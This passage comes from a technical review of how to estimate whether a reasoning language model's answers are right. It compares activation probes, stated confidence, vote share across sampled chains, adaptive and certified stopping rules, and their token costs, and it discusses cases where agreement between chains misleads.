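Because text-only services don't supply activations, Xi and colleagues used the probe's scores to train a model to state better confidence figures. They sampled 20 chains for each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and scored each chain with the probe. A program then replaced the confidence figures in each chain with the probe's score. In one chain, the model named York as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer was Glasgow, and the program replaced the 85 with the probe's score of 66.

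A second language model filtered out chains whose wording no longer matched the new number. The researchers then trained the base version of each model, which had no reasoning training, on 10,000 of the edited chains. In a variant, they gave every chain the average probe score for its question. The results below are averages over the three benchmarks not used in training.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, Qwen3-14B | AUROC, Qwen3-14B | ECE, Ministral-3-8B | AUROC, Ministral-3-8B |
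|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| Trained on measured solve rates | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Trained on each chain's probe score | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the question's average probe score | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

The improvement came from replacing the confidence figures. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B without replacing them, its ECE stayed at 0.522. The probe's own estimates were still better calibrated than the trained model's, with an ECE of 0.062 for Qwen3-14B on the same benchmarks.

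The probe's scores made better training labels than measured solve rates did, even though they were less accurate. For Qwen3-14B, the fraction of right answers in ten chains typically differed from a question's true solve rate by 0.077, while the average probe score over the same ten chains differed by 0.187. The advantage of the probe labels came mainly from questions the model almost never answered correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state what its own activations encode, but can only memorize the rest of the variation in solve rates question by question. Further experiments on Qwen3-14B fit this explanation but don't prove it.

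Training directly on correctness is a serious alternative. ConfTuner, an existing method that trains only the final confidence number this way, had an ECE of 0.125 and a higher AUROC of 0.815 in a single run on Qwen3-14B. But when a response also gave a confidence figure in its reasoning, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

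### Controls for length, token confidence and difficulty

A probe may do well because the activations it reads reflect the length of the chain, the model's token confidence or the difficulty of the question. If so, simpler measurements could replace it. Xi and colleagues tested some of these explanations by fitting a logistic regression to chain length, token probability, stated confidence and the number of hesitations in the text. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the regression had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe. On the other three benchmarks, the regression averaged 0.697 and the probe 0.795. The activations therefore contained information that these features did not, but the comparison included no direct measure of question difficulty.

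The advantage was smaller on hard mathematics problems. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe used the activations from successive steps of a chain and had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the gain was at least 0.05, and both gains were smaller than that.

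Another way to control for length is to remove its effect before fitting the probe. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a study of question difficulty, uses linear regression to predict both the activations and the probe's target from chain length, then subtracts those predictions. It also fits the same kind of probe to five simple properties of the prompt, such as word count, to see how much they explain without activations.

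The simplest check for difficulty is whether activations improve on a prediction made from the question alone. Bulut preregistered such a test on two small models. The baseline predicted whether a run would succeed from the question's difficulty level, topic and simple text counts, and its AUROC was 0.83. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, including the entropy and the geometry of the activations, raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so with only 17 test problems, the experiment could not rule out a moderate gain.

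*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) combined several of these controls. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. It answered artificial logic questions. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in chains that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

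Most of this advantage disappeared on a second set of 1,164 harder questions, where the comparison included facts about the question such as its length and the number of proof steps. Those facts and token confidence together had an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe alone had 0.683. Adding the probe to the other predictors raised their AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for this gain of 0.053 included zero.

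But question difficulty could not explain all of the probe's success. In 73 test pairs of chains on the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right chain higher 74% of the time. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%, so the signal was also visible in the text. It seems to have largely reflected how early a chain stated its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong chain usually stated its answer first. The probe picked the right chain in 76% of those pairs, compared with 52% of the others. On GSM8K, it picked the right chain in 53% of pairs, consistent with chance.

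### Which failures a probe misses

A good AUROC can hide large differences between kinds of error. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong chains by restarting the model from many points along each one and measuring how often it reached the right answer. They called a point recoverable if that rate was above 10% there or at any later point.

| Kind of wrong chain | Can the model still recover? |
|---|---|
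| Capability gap | Not even from the start |
| Lost partway | At first, but not after a certain step |
| Near miss | At every point tested |

An error counted as missed if the probe gave the finished chain a score of at least 0.5. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of chains that were lost partway and 47% of near misses. The miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%. Despite these misses, the scores were well calibrated overall, which was possible because wrong chains were a minority.

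This pattern is inconvenient because near misses are the errors that another attempt is likely to fix. On a question with a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, so more chains are unlikely to help. The probe also missed about four in five of these errors.

When Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on how often the restarts from wrong chains succeeded, it tended to score near misses higher than chains lost partway, the reverse of the original probe's ranking. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a low score can indicate different kinds of failure depending on the probe.

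In the same study, the researchers trained a probe to find the step at which a chain from the 4B model was lost. They tested it on 2,289 new cases against a rule that always guessed the same relative position, late in the chain. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five probes did, but only with one of two ways of weighting the training data. For the 8B model, the only probe they tested did worse than the rule.

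The activations may still contain information about where the reasoning failed. The labels came from only 4 to 16 restarts at every second step, so they could mark the wrong step. The activations saved for a step also sometimes came from an earlier part of the chain. For now, a sudden drop in a probe's score is not good evidence that the reasoning failed at that point.

### Moving a probe to another task

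Xi and colleagues also applied the TriviaQA probe for Qwen3-14B to MATH-500 without further training. It ranked the chains well, with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.638 for stated confidence. But its scores were far too low. The model was right on 94.4% of these chains and the probe's ECE was 0.398, so the average score must have been between 0.55 and 0.66. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, mainly because this benchmark is so easy for the model that high confidence is usually justified.

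Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in the opposite direction. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME but an ECE of 0.28. About 77% of intermediate answers were right on MATH and 35% on AIME, so scores calibrated on MATH would be too high on AIME. The ranking can also fail, as when a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.56 on the logic puzzles, barely better than chance.

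A few hundred labelled questions from the new task are enough to check the probe's AUROC. If the AUROC is still good, fitting a new slope and constant for w · h + b can correct the scale. If it has fallen to near 0.5, the probe needs new training data.

### Signs of leakage and distribution shift

Leakage gives a probe information during testing that it won't have in use. Kirin describes several cases from earlier versions of the same project. In one, a random split placed training examples built from the same source item on both sides. In another, the program cut each GSM8K solution where the reference answer first appeared, so the end of the text depended on whether the model had found the answer. On the logic task, the text used for a supposedly early prediction already stated the correct conclusion in 56% of cases.

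The token limit can also distort the labels. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's GSM8K answers counted as right, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers did. A probe trained on labels from the shorter limit would partly learn to predict which chains hit the limit.

| Problem | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Chains of one question in both training and test sets | AUROC falls after a new split by question |
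| Label affects where the text ends | Text length alone predicts the label unusually well |
| Answer already in the text of an "early" test | The signal disappears with an earlier cut |
| Token limit determines the label | Accuracy rises sharply with a higher limit |
| Layer or position chosen on the test set | AUROC falls on fresh questions from the same dataset |
| New task with a different success rate | AUROC holds, but most scores are too high or too low |
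| New kind of task | AUROC falls towards 0.5 |
| New temperature or model version | ECE or AUROC worsens on the original questions |

The effect of changing the sampling temperature after training a probe varies between models. Xi and colleagues applied probes trained on chains sampled at a temperature of 0.6 to chains sampled at 1.5. For Qwen3-14B, the average ECE was 0.043, slightly better than the 0.047 of a probe trained at 1.5. For Ministral-3-8B, it was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a probe trained at 1.5.

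A new model version may change the activations. Kirin found that probes for ranking finished answers transferred well between closely related versions of Ouro, losing at most 0.028 in accuracy. That is encouraging for minor updates, but it doesn't show that a correctness probe would stay calibrated after one, so it is safer to repeat the test on labelled questions after each update.

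## Combining signals and deciding how many chains to pay for

Users of hosted models can't read the activations that a probe needs, but they can always ask the model to state its confidence, which adds only a few tokens to the chain. The stated confidence tends to be far too high, but it can still help to rank answers, especially when combined with the vote from a second chain.

### Asking the model how sure it is

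The usual prompt asks for an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried four versions of this prompt on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. The simplest version asked only for an answer and a confidence. The others told the model to reason step by step, to rate every step, or to list its five best guesses with a confidence for each. The wording mattered much less than it does for models without reasoning training.

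All four models were overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They looked well calibrated on easy benchmarks and poorly calibrated on hard ones. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across five benchmarks was −1. A model that always stated 90% confidence would produce this pattern, because its ECE would be the gap between 90% and its accuracy. Claude departed furthest from the pattern, with a correlation of −0.69, although five benchmarks is a small sample.

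More reasoning improved calibration only where it also improved accuracy. On GPQA, switching from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and the models became more confident in their wrong answers, so the ECE rose. This is compatible with Podolak and Verma's finding that longer chains improve the AUROC of stated confidence, since a model can state higher confidence in all its answers and still get better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

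As a second pass, Mei and colleagues gave the finished chain to a model in a fresh session and told it to look for flaws. In one case, the first pass gave 1961 as the year an artwork was commissioned, with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The second pass found that the date was based on biographical guesswork and lowered the confidence to 20%. Such checks improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

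Del and colleagues compared three prompts that ask for a confidence estimate along with the answer and three that ask for one in a second pass over the whole chain. In mathematics, the best second-pass prompt had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.732 for the best single-pass prompt, and the differences in other subjects were equally small. A second pass therefore adds little for the compute needed to run a reasoning model again.

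### What training can change

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the model and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When they rewarded only correct answers, the AUROC of a 7B model's stated confidence on mathematics problems fell from 0.644 to 0.502, no better than chance. When they also rewarded accurate confidence before and after the reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.806 and the ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.028.

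Part of such an improvement can come from stating lower confidence on every question. On GPQA, the same training cut the 7B model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.584 to 0.585. After training, its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had by always stating its average accuracy of 38.2%. The 30B model did get better at separating right answers from wrong ones on GPQA, where its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731.

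Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify an obstacle to this kind of training. In three open-weight models, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes, so a model that nearly always writes 0.95 will rarely be rewarded for writing 0.3, even when 0.3 would have scored better. Wang and colleagues prove that the training update for each number is proportional to the probability of writing it. After one standard form of this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

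Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They sample 50 responses to each training question and set each response's confidence target to the average of the question's solve rate and the response's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the solve rate is 0.4, correct responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, so the average target across all responses is still 0.4. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses.

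This preparation improved the average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With the standard method, the ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On general questions unlike the training data, the ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, which is still a large error if the model's stated confidence is to be read as a probability. Users of hosted models can't apply this training, so they have to measure how useful their model's stated confidence is.

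### Adding stated confidence to vote share

Del and colleagues tested how the two signals work together in three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The 17 tasks comprised three in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects and six in a humanities group that also includes law and business. They sampled ten chains per question, repeatedly drew K of the ten, and measured how well each score predicted whether the majority answer was right. The combined score is

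S = λV + (1 − λ)C̄,

where V is the vote share and C̄ is the average confidence stated in the chains that gave the majority answer. They set λ to 0.5. If six of ten chains answer 42 with an average stated confidence of 0.9, then S = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. This number is for ranking answers and is not a calibrated probability.

| Score | Chains | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other STEM | AUROC, humanities |
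|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combination | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combination | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In each group of subjects, the combination with two chains had a higher average AUROC than either signal alone with eight. It beat stated confidence from a single chain by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other groups. Some of that gain comes from sampling a second chain. When both methods used two chains, the combination beat stated confidence by 0.108 in mathematics and by about 0.045 elsewhere. Adding six more chains to the combination raised its AUROC by only 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere.

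The AIME competition problems were an exception. Stated confidence from one chain had an AUROC of 0.664, while vote share reached 0.826 with two chains and 0.900 with eight, just above the 0.895 of the two-chain combination. The test had 60 problems and the standard errors were 0.05 or more, so it is uncertain whether eight-chain vote share is better than the combination. On GPQA Diamond and law, one of the signals with eight chains also slightly beat the two-chain combination. On the other 14 tasks, the combination beat both signals with eight chains.

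Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology, and compared the scores at equal token budgets. Vote share was a markedly weaker signal with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong. Short chains have an advantage in this comparison because more of them fit in the same budget, which gives more votes. The result doesn't mean low effort is better in general, since users also care how often the answers are right.

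### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

With two chains, the vote share can only be 1 or 0.5, so many questions tie. Ties get only half credit in the AUROC, so any informative second score will raise the AUROC by separating the tied questions.

At λ = 0.5, the two-chain combination nearly always ranks questions whose chains agree above those whose chains disagree, and uses stated confidence to order the questions within each group. Agreement adds 0.25 to the score compared with disagreement. A question whose chains disagree can overcome that gap only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher, which is rare when nearly all stated confidences are above 0.5.

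A rough calculation shows that this could account for most of the gain. Suppose two chains agree on 90% of the questions where the returned answer is right and on 49% of those where it is wrong. The vote share then ranks 46% of right-wrong pairs correctly, reverses 5% and leaves 49% tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.705, close to the 0.706 measured in mathematics. To raise this to 0.842, stated confidence would have to order 78% of the tied pairs correctly. On its own, it ordered 73% of all pairs correctly, so the required 78% is only a little higher than expected. The agreement rates are invented, but other rates that fit the measured AUROC lead to similar conclusions if the chains agree on most right answers.

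Two further results fit this explanation. The AUROC hardly changed with λ as long as both signals had some weight, even when λ was so high that stated confidence could do little more than break ties. The gain over vote share also shrank as more chains increased the number of values vote share could take, from 0.136 with two chains to 0.090 with eight in mathematics, and from 0.116 to 0.057 in the humanities. Del and colleagues instead emphasize that the two signals are least correlated when K is small. But some of the rise in correlation as K grows is expected, because averaging over more chains makes both signals less noisy.

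The gain still helps a user who has to rank questions, but another informative score from the same chains, such as their length, might break the ties about as well. Anyone with labelled questions can check this by computing each candidate score's AUROC on only the questions where both chains agreed.

Stated confidence isn't always good enough for this purpose. Zollo and colleagues found that its AUROC averaged 0.635 across nine reasoning models and five tasks, compared with 0.836 for vote share over 100 chains. Ding averaged the ranks of several signals on 50 GPQA questions for GPT-4.1 mini, a model without reasoning training. The combined signal had a rank correlation of 0.30 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for vote share alone.

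### Stopping when the votes are clear

Using the same K for every question wastes chains on easy ones. Adaptive stopping looks at the votes as they arrive and stops once the leader seems safe. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a widely used rule, called Adaptive-Consistency, that compares only the two leading answers. If they have v₁ and v₂ votes, the leader's true share θ of the votes between them gets the distribution

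θ ~ Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1),

which assumes that every value of θ was equally likely before sampling. The rule stops when the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 passes a threshold such as 0.95. After three unanimous chains this probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94, and after four it is 0.97, so sampling stops at four. A single dissenting vote delays the stop until the count is 6–1. At 6–3, the probability is only 0.83 and sampling continues.

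*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews several alternatives. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops sampling when all answers within a recent window agree. BlendASC shares one budget across a set of questions and gives more chains to the uncertain ones. ReASC, introduced in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026), also uses the token probabilities in each chain, so it can't be used with models that don't supply them.

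*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested several rules on stored answers to 2,000 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with a limit of 16 calls per question. The table shows how many calls each rule saved and how often its answer differed from the full vote's.

| Rule for stopping | Calls saved | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.95 | 40.8% | 0.30% |
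| Four answers in a window agree | 37.2% | 0.45% |
| The remaining votes can't change the winner | 28.4% | 0% |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.99 | 25.4% | 0% |
| One answer has more than 8 votes | 22.3% | 0% |
| Eight answers in a window agree | 15.3% | 0% |

Only the rules about the remaining votes and about 8 votes guarantee the same answer as the full vote. For most purposes, though, saving two fifths of the calls is worth changing three answers in a thousand.

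Ding simulated a similar rule on stored samples from the GPT-4.1 family. It used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, a reduction of 60%. The error rate of the majority answer stayed at 60.3%, so the rule reduced sampling without making the result trustworthy. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini needed 82% fewer samples, or about nine per question. These reductions are large partly because 50 samples is a high starting number. With a limit of eight chains, Adaptive-Consistency at 0.95 can cut the number by at most half, because it never stops before the fourth.

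Early stopping changes what the vote share means. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, and sampling stops if the first four chains agree. This happens 16% of the time and gives a vote share of 1, but in about one in six of these cases the chains agree on the less likely answer. Accuracy measured at each vote share with a fixed K doesn't apply to these results, so a user has to measure it again with the stopping rule in place.

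Tokens can also be saved within a single chain by interrupting it repeatedly to ask for its current answer and stopping once the replies agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 such rules, and none met all three criteria they had set in advance for safety and savings. One rule saved 32% of the tokens, but one in nine of its stops settled on an answer that the chain would later have abandoned. Requiring longer agreement reduced this to about 7% of stops but cut the saving to 8%. Repeated replies from one unfinished chain rely on the same partial reasoning, whereas separate complete chains can reach their answers by different routes.

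### What a certified majority guarantees

The Adaptive-Consistency probability is hard to interpret as an error rate because the rule checks it after every chain, and each check is another chance for a lucky run of votes to end the sampling. An *anytime-valid* rule limits the total chance of a false result, however many checks are made.

Such rules often work like a bet. Suppose we choose a candidate answer and a rival in advance and start with a stake of 1. Each vote for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, each vote for the rival multiplies it by 0.5, and other votes leave it unchanged. If the rival is at least as likely as the candidate, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight straight votes for the candidate raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the possibility that the rival is at least as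 likely. Six votes for the candidate and three for the rival leave the stake at only 1.4.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, built a stopping rule of this kind called the Martingale Majority Certificate. It sorts the votes into the leader, the runner-up and all other answers, then tests the leader against the runner-up and against the others combined. If the two most likely answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected number of chains is roughly

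N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε),

where ε is the permitted chance of a false certificate. With ε = 0.05, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 take about 8 chains, 0.6 and 0.3 take about 60, and 0.45 and 0.40 take about 2,000. Certifying close calls is therefore too expensive for models with long chains.

A clear favourite can also fail the test against the others combined. An answer with probability 0.4 can't pass if six other answers have 0.1 each, because the five left after setting aside the runner-up total 0.5. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing whether an answer chosen in advance is more likely than each other answer separately. It also puts an upper bound on the probability of any answer that hasn't yet appeared, so it doesn't need a list of possible answers.

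Both certificates concern the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. In the ambiguous question from the start, 18 has a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, 24, has 0.4. The formula gives about 150 chains for a certificate, which would almost certainly be for 18. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the error of the majority vote shrinks exponentially with the number of chains if the correct answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, sampling more chains makes the vote more likely to choose it.

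The guarantee also assumes independent chains. Some systems save tokens by writing the first part of the reasoning once and branching from it. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that chains with a shared beginning are correlated, and distinguishes the model's most likely answer after that particular beginning from its most likely answer overall. If the shared part already assumes one reading of the ambiguous question, sampling a hundred branches can certify the answer to that reading without revealing the other.

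### Predicting agreement from one chain

For a large number of questions, training a model to predict agreement can take less compute than sampling several chains for each question. The agreement predictor of Zollo and colleagues, described earlier, needs one chain per new question and no answer key. The table shows how well its scores predicted correctness, averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

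| Score | Chains per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole chain | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Same, converted using agreement | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Agreement predictor, 2 chains per training question | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement predictor, 5 chains per training question | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same classifier trained on correctness | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
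| Vote share | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The predictor matched the calibration of 100 chains but lost much of their ability to rank answers. Correct labels would recover only a little of that loss, since the classifier trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.732. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from using a single chain, although the classifier was trained on only 400 questions and might improve with more. The version for text-only models had an AUROC of 0.705.

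Training used few chains, 800 in total for the version with two per question and 1,400 for the version with five. The results were weaker when the new questions came from a different language or dataset. The two-chain version then had an average ECE of 0.110, still better than the 0.175 of raw token probability. Converting token probabilities worked less well after such a change. When Zollo and colleagues moved between two mathematics datasets, the conversion raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140.

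Another approach is to train the model to state how consistently it answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model without reasoning training, and preregistered the method and the criteria for success. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence from 5% to 95%. He planned to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers.

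The experiment failed, with the AUROC of the stated confidence falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. Of the 1,107 questions left after filtering, 87% had the maximum target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The models in Wang and colleagues' study had a similar problem because they rarely produced low numbers.

Cacioli then departed from the preregistered plan by removing the filter. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, but its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so it was badly calibrated. Its accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original model's. Cacioli compares this AUROC with 0.999 for ten-sample self-consistency, but that score counts correct answers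 using the answer key, so it is weak evidence of how well vote share would have done.

### What each estimate costs

Suppose every chain takes 10,000 tokens. Sampling eight chains then uses 80,000 tokens per question. Training a probe on one chain for each of 10,000 questions uses 100 million tokens, but the probe then needs only one chain per question, which saves 70,000 tokens each time. The savings equal the tokens used for training after 100,000,000 / 70,000, or about 1,430, questions.

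That figure excludes labeling. If a person needs five minutes to grade each answer, 10,000 answers take more than 800 hours, which may cost far more than the tokens. An agreement predictor trained on 800 chains needs no grading, and after about 115 questions it has saved as many tokens as the 8 million its training required.

The break-even point also depends on the alternative. Compared with sampling two chains and using their stated confidence, a probe saves only 10,000 tokens per question and takes 10,000 questions to offset its training, while the agreement predictor takes 800. These calculations assume that the score requiring less compute is good enough to replace the other, which users can establish only by testing on their own questions.

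Extra chains can also improve the answer, which a score from one chain can't do. But if each chain is right with probability p and a coin toss settles disagreements, two chains return the right answer with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as one chain. The second chain therefore improves only the uncertainty estimate, and voting can start to raise accuracy with the third.

Eight chains run in parallel finish when the slowest one does, while a rule that checks the votes after every chain has to wait for each in turn. Running chains in batches is a compromise between waiting time and token use. For example, a system could run four chains together and add four more only if they disagree. If the first four agree on 70% of questions, the system averages 5.2 chains, or 52,000 tokens, per question, and users wait for a second round on only 30% of questions.

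| Method | Access | Labels for training | Chains per new question | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | None | 1 | One chain |
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | None | 1 | One chain |
| Probe for correctness | Activations | Often thousands | 1 | One chain |
| Agreement predictor | Activations, or text and a small model | None, but 800 or more training chains | 1 | One chain |
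| Vote share with stated confidence | Text | None | 2 | Slower of two chains |
| Vote share | Text | None | 8 | Slowest of eight chains |
| Semantic entropy | Text and an entailment model | None | 8 | Slowest of eight chains, plus grouping |
| Adaptive stopping in batches of four | Text | None | 4 or 8 | One or two rounds |
| Certified majority | Text | None | About 8 for a clear favourite, 60 or more for a closer vote | Many rounds, unless run in large batches |

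The methods that need no labels for training still need a few hundred graded questions for calibration.

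## When agreement or disagreement between chains misleads

Ten chains may all answer 42 because they made the same mistake, or give ten different answers that are all right because the question has many acceptable answers. In both cases, the share of chains that give an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, and sampling more chains only makes the estimate of that share more precise. A few extra runs of a different kind can often identify the cause.

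### Agreement on a wrong answer

In Ding's audit, 53 participants tested the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Vote share was only weakly correlated with the correctness of the majority answer. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 had a 48% error rate at high agreement, only four percentage points below its 52% error rate over all GPQA cases.

Greater agreement didn't correspond to greater accuracy across models either. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 averaged a vote share of 0.89 and was right 48% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.82 and was right 52% of the time.

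Many of these errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested the question, and on 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one. The participants wrote their own prompts, so a single unlucky wording can't explain the repeated errors. But only two or three participants tested a typical question, and they may have shared code.

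Ding suspects that a minority of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make the models look worse than they are. On one question, the answer key gives B, but GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D. The participants did not record the exact model versions, so Ding reran 48 questions on fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with one another more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, with equal accuracy.

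### Votes for a letter

On a multiple-choice question, chains can agree because the model favours a particular letter, regardless of which answer it labels. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct twelve times. Two models answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

The most-voted option was the same in all three orders for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose each letter equally often.

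GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the order of the answer options changed, although there were so few questions that the intervals overlap. A preference for certain letters can't explain this fall by itself, because the right answers were spread evenly over the letters in the original order. The model may have seen the questions with their options in that order during training, or the fall may be partly chance.

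How much the option letters affect a model's answers probably depends on the model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found a shared pattern of letter preference in their errors, but the pattern depended mostly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Rotating the order of the answer options also guards against position bias. With four options and twelve chains, one can run three chains in each rotation and count votes by the content of the option rather than its letter. If a model chose C every time, each option would get three votes, and the vote share would fall from 1 to 0.25.

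### Why more chains repeat the error

Chains can share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. In the test by Arana and colleagues, about a fifth of the majority answers were wrong, and all five chains gave the same wrong answer in 40 of 520 cases, or one in 13. If each chain were wrong on a random fifth of questions, independently of the others, all five would be wrong on only about one question in 3,000.

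The chains are sampled independently, but from the same distribution p(a | x), which depends on the model's training and the wording of the question. Sampling more chains reduces sampling error but doesn't remove errors that all the chains share, such as a false belief or a misread phrase.

Bahuguna's results for two small models without reasoning training show that high agreement can be badly misleading on hard questions. Among the GPQA questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% of the time for Llama-3-8B. Llama's accuracy on these questions was lower than in its low-agreement group. Bahuguna could not find a mechanism for this failure.

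A correct minority answer is also hard to identify by its probability. When a Qwen chain disagreed with the majority, it typically gave its own letter a probability at least 700 million times that of the next most likely letter, so confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Weighting the votes by confidence improves little on a plain majority vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

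### Why agreement looks better in other studies

Other evidence is much more favourable to agreement. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that consistent answers tend to be right and found that it often held across eight datasets. Del and colleagues found that vote share over eight chains from reasoning models had an AUROC of about 0.8 in mathematics. Welch and colleagues found that vote share held up far better than answer-token probability when their models started to reason.

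Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Let m be the fraction of majority answers that are right. If no two vote shares tie, the rank correlation with correctness is

ρ = √(12 m(1 − m)) × (AUROC − 0.5).

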